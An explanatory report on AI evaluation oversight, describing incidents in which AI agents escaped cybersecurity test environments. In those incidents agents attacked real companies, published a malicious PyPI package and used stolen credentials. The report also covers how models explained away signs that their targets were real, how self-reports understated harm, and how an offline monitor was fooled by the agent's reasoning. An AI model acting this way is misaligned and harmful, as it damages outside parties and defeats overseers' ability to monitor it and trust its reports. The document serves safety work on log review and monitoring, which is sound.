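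Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the first three cases. In four runs of one exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and Mythos 5 used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's infrastructure. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded the target was real.

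| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into outside systems |
| April | The earliest of the other three incidents occurs |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses that its own models escaped a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI models |
| July 23 | Anthropic begins to review 141,006 test runs |
| July 24 | Anthropic has identified three incidents |
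| August | Anthropic finds logs that its first search missed, including the January incident |

Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about the open connection until the July review, and the two victims Anthropic could reach had not noticed the intrusions. Scoring would probably not have revealed the intrusions either, because success in the exercise means retrieving the secret text. The Mythos 5 run ran out of time while the model was preparing another malicious package. An evaluator who saw only the result would presumably have taken the run for an ordinary failure.

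The logs were already available, so the problem was in selecting and reading them. Anthropic acknowledges that both companies could have reviewed logs and network records more thoroughly, and that live monitoring would have helped. But reading logs at random would probably not have been enough. The July review found six affected runs, or one in 23,500, so a random sample of 1,000 logs would have had only a 4 percent chance of including any. Once Anthropic looked specifically for internet access, it found three incidents within a day.

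That search began because another company had disclosed a similar problem. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited use inside the company revealed failures in a long-running model that the tests before deployment had not captured. OpenAI paused access and added monitoring of whole runs instead of single actions. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI noticed some escapes from test environments because the models got out to announce that they had finished their work. Escapes for other reasons might go unnoticed, so the known incidents may overrepresent those that leave an obvious trace.

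Anthropic also found that its tests of these models before release had never included an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within the permitted systems. After reading the logs, its researchers built a simulated version. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs, compared with 31 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 percent for Claude Mythos 5.1. These rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use, because the program running the simulation is designed to provoke bad behavior. But they show that the failure was easy to produce once Anthropic knew which situation to set up.

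### Where in the log to look

Someone who opens the right log can still miss the important part. The main events in the Mythos 5 run were far apart.

| Actions | What Mythos 5 did |
|---|---|
| 30 | Reached the real internet |
| 60–69 | Decided to upload a malicious package |
| 85–300 | Tried many email providers in order to open a PyPI account |
| 300–560 | Looked for a phone number and briefly for money |
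| 1,395–1,450 | Published the package, which real systems installed |
| 1,456–1,560 | Collected credentials and used them against a real company |
| 1,685–1,881 | Tried a second malicious package |

A random excerpt of 100 consecutive actions would have about a 15 percent chance of including any part of the publication or the break-in. The first 100 actions reveal more, including the decision to upload the package and a remark that PyPI's protection against bots "smells like the REAL internet". One action later, Mythos 5 wrote that uploading to the real PyPI would be wrong, then concluded that it was probably in a simulation.

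An evaluator who relied on the agent's own account would have learned much less. Anthropic's researchers cut off copies of the log at various points and asked Mythos 5 at each one whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the decision to upload the package, it acknowledged this possibility in about 88 percent of its answers. That fell to about 15 percent by action 250 and close to zero by the time the package went online. A report written at that point would almost certainly have described the whole exercise as harmless. Mythos 5 also acknowledged possible harm more often when the researchers described the question as a private note (27 percent of answers, compared with 13 percent otherwise).

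Anthropic also changed its reading of the logs. In July it judged that the incidents were closer to operational failures than to model failures, because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. In September it attributed the incidents partly to recklessness and a tendency to explain away inconvenient evidence, and it regretted drawing such strong conclusions about Claude's beliefs from what Claude had written.

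In the later assessment, the researchers also edited the log and let Mythos 5 continue from the edited version. They added signs that the target was real at the point just before the model committed to its plan. With these signs, Mythos 5 wrote that the target might be real in about 88 percent of continuations, up from about 11 percent, but it acted outside the test environment about 45 percent of the time with or without them. Only an unambiguous statement that the system was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route. The original log could not have shown how the model would respond to these changes, since it contains only one continuation.

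The research model's log misleads in the other direction. An evaluator who read all of it would see the model recognize its mistake and stop, and would probably rate that decision highly. But when the researchers reran parts of the episode, the model continued its attack in most of the reruns. Anthropic therefore suspects the good ending was partly luck. To judge how reliably an agent behaves in a situation, evaluators need to see several runs as well as a complete log.

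### Programs that choose which logs people read

Because people can't read everything, developers use programs to pick out suspicious runs. METR uses language models, keyword searches and some manual checking to search its logs for cheating, such as exploiting a flaw in the scoring. Several people then review the flagged runs and change the scores where necessary. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning detected many cases of cheating.

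Such a program, called a monitor, can miss cases. METR's February 2026 progress report describes experiments in which one model did an assigned task while sometimes pursuing a second one, and another model reviewed its actions. The reviewer's accuracy in spotting the second task depended on the relative strength of the two models. A monitor that worked well on last year's agents may therefore do worse on stronger ones.

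Anthropic ran several of its monitors on the logs of the first three break-ins. The offline monitor reads logs after the fact, looking mainly for sabotage and unusual recklessness. The auto-mode classifier normally blocks dangerous actions when Claude works as a programmer, and the cyber classifiers block attempts to use Claude for hacking. The table shows what share of each agent's actions these monitors would have flagged or blocked.

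| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline monitor | About 1% | About 50% during the attack | Flagged the incident, share not given |
| Auto-mode classifier | 66% | 55% | 7% |
| Cyber classifiers | More than 40% | More than 40% | More than 40% |

The offline monitor would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident, which Anthropic considers the most worrying of the three. Mythos 5 kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, which led the monitor to classify the activity as permitted. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50 percent of the actions.

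Removing the reasoning is not a general solution. Without it, the monitor missed the research model's break-in, possibly because the actions and results alone did not make the harm clear. The monitor had caught this incident only because the model wrote in its reasoning that it had caused harm. A developer could run the monitor both with and without the reasoning and have people read every log that either version flags. This would have caught all three incidents, but also raised more false alarms.

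The cyber classifiers would be of little use for choosing logs from security tests, even though they look like the most dependable monitors in the table. They react within the first few pages of text, probably because the instructions describe an attack. They would therefore flag nearly every exercise of this kind, so Anthropic leaves them switched off in such tests. The auto-mode classifier tends to flag too little, because its instructions permit normal capture-the-flag activity and the research model's attack looked much like a normal exercise. Anthropic has since built monitors specifically to detect escapes from test environments, and reports that they do so reliably.

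Language models are less dependable at catching poor judgment than at catching forbidden actions. Hong found that the models in the Epoch tests preferred their own output to better work by people. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In another METR task, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the tests useful. If a model chose which products a person should review, it could miss weak work that an expert would reject at once.

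### Finding out what the monitors missed

A developer who reads only flagged logs can count false alarms but not missed failures. Anthropic's first search, for example, relied on an AI agent to find the runs with possible internet access and missed a whole set of them. Anthropic discovered this by accident while collecting logs for METR's independent investigation.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million logs, including many from training and from tests unrelated to security. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million logs, or 1.9 percent. Claude reviewed these in the second stage. There were too many for people to review, since one person spending a minute on each log would have needed about 77 working years. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar severity.

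Finding all four again is encouraging but weak evidence that the search misses little. A search that catches only 47 percent of such incidents would still find all four about 5 percent of the time. Anthropic also knew about these four when it designed the search, so they may have been easier to find than an unfamiliar kind of failure. A search for unexpected connections also would not single out a run in which internet access was intended. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident of this kind, in which the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 access to the internet.

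To estimate how much a monitor misses, people also have to read a random sample of the logs that it did not flag. METR's description of its procedure mentions no such sample. Suppose a monitor flags 1,000 of 100,000 logs, and people confirm a failure in 200 of them. They also read 1,000 of the other 99,000 logs, chosen at random, and find two failures. Each of these stands for 99 logs, so the estimated share of failures that the monitor caught is

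$$\frac{200}{200 + 2 \times 99} \approx 50\%$$

Without the random sample, the 200 confirmed failures might look like a nearly complete count. The estimate of missed failures is rough because it depends on just two logs. The monitor could plausibly have missed between about 24 and 715 failures, which means that it caught between 22 and 89 percent of all failures. Reading more of the unflagged logs would narrow this range.

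The people who read the sample also have to recognize failures. If they read the agent's reasoning first, it could mislead them as it misled the offline monitor. One precaution would be to show them the reasoning only after they have judged the actions and results. Anthropic's researchers faced a similar problem with the language models that classified text for their investigation. They read through the flagged outputs but could not check every classification by hand, so they trusted differences between experimental conditions more than any single rate.
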